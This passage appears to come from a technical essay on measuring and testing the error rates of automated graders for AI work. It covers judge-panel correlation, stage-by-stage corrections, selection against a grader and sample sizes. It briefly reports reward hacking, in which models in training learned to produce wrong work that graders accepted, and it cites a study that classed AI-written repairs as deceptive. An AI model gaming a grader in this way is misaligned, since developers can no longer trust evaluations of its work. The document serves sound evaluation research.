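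Requiring unanimity lowers false accepts but raises false rejects. In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025), two models had to agree that a Lean statement matched its English original. Together they accepted 5.8% of the unfaithful statements but rejected 40% of the faithful ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure how much independent evidence a panel of judges provides. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of n judges has

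n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

effective votes. For ten judgments from five open models with two prompts each, ρ was 0.21, which makes about 3.5 effective votes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.56, so the three together had 1.4. On average each of the three was right 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 98% of the time, but it was right only 93% of the time.

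The errors of frontier models from different companies were about as strongly correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Pairing a frontier model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small models were less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven did slightly worse than the three frontier judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge beat the whole panel. These judges had no tools, so the exact correlations may differ for translators.

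### Correcting one stage at a time

To find the source of a grader's errors, a developer can correct one stage, leave the rest unchanged, and grade the same work again. To correct the translation stage, for example, a person writes the right query for each item, and the grader reads the tool's answer as usual. With the invented values, the results on wrong work would be as follows.

| Correction | False accept rate | Reduction in percentage points |
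|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | – |
| All work goes to the tool | 9.8% | 1.0 |
| Every query is faithful | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| The tool is never wrong | 10.7% | 0.1 |
| The grader reads every answer correctly | 9.2% | 1.6 |

The reductions add up to 10.0 points instead of 10.8 because the stages interact. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026), which studies repairs that models propose for faulty data, measures interaction as the gain from replacing two components together minus the gains from replacing each alone.

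Two errors can interact so strongly that the verdict stays wrong until both are corrected. Suppose a grader runs the tests on an old version of a file, which passes, and would have ignored a failed test anyway. Correcting only the file name doesn't help because the grader ignores the failure, and correcting only how the grader reads the results doesn't help because the old version still passes. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) therefore records a replacement that brings no improvement as "unresolved", since a later component may be hiding the benefit.

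Corrections to early stages may also work less well. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that navigate by following spoken-style directions. Supplying the expected output of whichever ability had failed repaired 81% to 97% of failures. Repair rates were lower for perception, memory and planning than for the final decision, because an early mistake can affect everything after it.

Developers need to measure both error rates after each substitution. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 in an existing grader of web tasks. On 140 recorded runs, the false accept rate fell from 45% to 10%, but the false reject rate rose from 24% to 44%. Their own grader, which also used GPT-5.2 but selected screenshots separately for each criterion, had rates of 1% and 32%, so GPT-5.2 alone doesn't explain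 that grader's advantage.

### Labels for failed runs

Substitution takes a lot of work, so it helps to know where to start. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require online tools. Their reviewers sorted failures into tool selection, tool input and interpretation, which closely match routing, translation and reading. The paper also reports the share of failures in each of 11 narrower types, which the table groups by stage.

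| Stage | Failure types | Share of about 6,900 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | No tool used (10.5%), wrong tool (9.0%) | 19.5% |
| Translation | Right tool with wrong or missing arguments | 6.9% |
| Reading | Outputs combined wrongly (12.0%), output misread (7.6%) | 19.6% |
| No single stage | Stopped too early (18.7%), misunderstood the task (15.1%), did not recover from a tool error (10.3%), others (9.9%) | 54.0% |

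The share of errors attributed to translation is probably too low. A model that misunderstands the task may send a well-formed query about the wrong thing, and the failure then counts as a misunderstanding.

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) gave each of 170 failed runs one of nine labels, based on the first failure from which the agent did not recover. Misread tool output accounted for 21% to 34% of the failures in each of four groups of runs. In one case, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options although the tool's response contained a different number. Invalid calls accounted for at most 2.2%. Drift could still be common, because the invalid-call label covers calls with a faulty format, and a drifted query usually runs without any error.

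Both studies concern agents that carry out tasks, so graders may have a different mix of failures. The mix also varies between models. In MCP-Atlas, stopping too early made up 41% of GPT-5.4's failures but 4% of GPT-5.5's, while the share of wrongly combined outputs rose from 11% to 20%.

Labels can also overlap, as some did in the failures Findeis and colleagues inspected, and they can be wrong. Barke and colleagues spent 62.5 hours labelling the 170 runs by hand. Their automatic system found the exact step in about 83% of runs on one set of short tasks, but in only 43% of longer shopping tasks. Labels are therefore most useful for choosing which substitution to try first.

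### Selecting work that the grader accepts

The rates so far apply to solutions that weren't selected using the grader. But often a model writes many solutions and the system keeps one that the grader accepts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this method can improve accuracy only up to a limit, because more attempts make the grader more likely to accept something but don't make an accepted solution more likely to be correct.

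Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts, and the system stops at the first solution the grader passes. Using the invented error rates, the grader passes 10.8% of wrong solutions and fails 13.2% of correct ones. Each attempt then has a 4.3% chance (0.05 × 0.868) of producing a correct solution that passes and a 10.3% chance (0.95 × 0.108) of producing a wrong one that passes.

| Maximum attempts | Ends with a correct solution | Ends with a wrong solution | Nothing passes |
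|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 10.3% | 85.4% |
| 10 | 23.6% | 55.8% | 20.6% |
| 100 | 29.7% | 70.3% | Almost 0% |

About 70% of the accepted solutions are wrong, no matter how many attempts the model makes. If the model solved the problem half the time, only 11% would be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong solutions are penalized. One likely reason is that the problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones, on which an accepted solution is most likely to be wrong.

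Choosing the highest-scoring attempt can make a rare grading error much more common in the final answers. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that always earns full marks, and no other attempt earns full marks. The system picks a flawed attempt 1% of the time when it generates one attempt, 15% with 16 and 63% with 100. A developer who tested the grader on 50 random attempts would have a 60% chance of never seeing the flaw.

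A better grader still helps. Kang and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two equally likely answers, rejecting wrong answers more reliably always raises the chance that the best of several attempts is correct.

Training against a grader applies the same pressure repeatedly, because each accepted solution makes similar ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of this. If the errors are random, they mostly slow learning, by a factor of

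J = 1 − false accept rate − false reject rate,

which is 0.76 for the invented rates. Errors that the model can learn to trigger do more damage, and in some studies models came to produce mostly wrong work of a kind that the grader reliably accepted.

A low initial error rate does not guarantee a good training outcome. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with a checker that accepted any number close enough to the right answer. Removing the half of this range on one side of the right answer lowered the initial false accept rate but made the training outcome worse, probably because every false accept now pushed the model in the same direction.

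In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to meet lists of criteria for medical answers. Every 25 training steps, three stronger judges checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

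False accepts don't always become more common during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models with either about three tests per task or about a hundred extra tests. The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but the share of false accepts didn't grow over 400 steps, and the two versions of the main model did about equally well on new tasks. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and checking 16 solutions per task before training predicted well which tasks would produce false accepts. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models and longer training may behave differently.

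### A test protocol

A developer can test each stage separately with items whose right answers are known, then test the whole grader.

| Stage | Known-wrong items | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Wrong work that only a tool is likely to expose | Whether the grader calls the right tool |
| Translation | Wrong work, including small slips that are easy to repair | Whether the query is still false |
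| Tool | False statements and faulty programs, sent directly | Whether the tool returns yes |
| Reading | Fixed outputs that show a failure, a timeout or a cut-off list | Whether the grader treats them as a pass |
| Whole grader | Wrong work from the source it will grade | Whether the work passes |

Each stage also needs matching correct items to measure false rejects. Program checkers like Blum and Kannan's, for tools that have them, can keep testing the tool's answers after the grader goes into use.

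The people who have to label the work miss faults too. In the study by Rosset and colleagues, annotators judged recorded runs before seeing the automatic grader's reasoning. After seeing it, they changed 17% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some of them may have deferred to the grader, so another person should settle the changed cases without seeing the grader's verdict.

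The number of items a test needs depends on the rate it measures. If a grader passes 11 of 100 wrong items, the 95% confidence interval for its false accept rate runs from 6% to 19%. If it passes 108 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 9% and 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in that rate from 10.8% to 7.1%, a test needs about 930 wrong items for each version of the grader, though fewer may be enough if both versions grade the same items.

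Rarer errors take larger samples to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a grader's false-accept rate is below 1%, a developer needs to test it on 299 wrong items and find no false accepts. The same arithmetic applies to faults that a test suite misses.

Striking figures from small samples can be very imprecise. *TerraProbe* (2026) classed 71% of one set of AI-written repairs as deceptive, but the set had only 14 cases, and the confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%. For the 22 unfaithful translations among 117 incorrect steps in the linear algebra course, the interval runs from 13% to 27%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the steps came from only 23 sessions and one student's steps tend to resemble each other. In such cases, the developer should calculate the interval by resampling whole students or whole proofs.

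With both error rates, one can also correct the share of work that passes. If a grader passes a share p of all work, the share that is really correct is

(p − false accept rate) / J.

For p = 70% and the invented rates, this gives 78%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives how to split a fixed number of labelled items between correct and wrong ones so that the interval for this estimate is as short as possible. In this example, its approximate rule gives about 720 correct and 280 wrong items out of 1,000. A developer who mainly wants to know the false accept rate should use more wrong items.

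Reports should give both error rates with their intervals and calculate each rate with the right denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues list false positives of 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini on medical answers, but that is a share of all its judgments, so the share of unmet criteria that it marked as met must be higher.

Error rates measured on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify any use of the same rates for different models and to compare J between models. For a grader used in training, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the outputs of the model being trained, at the start and end of training. They cite a checker whose false accept rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it checked became stronger.
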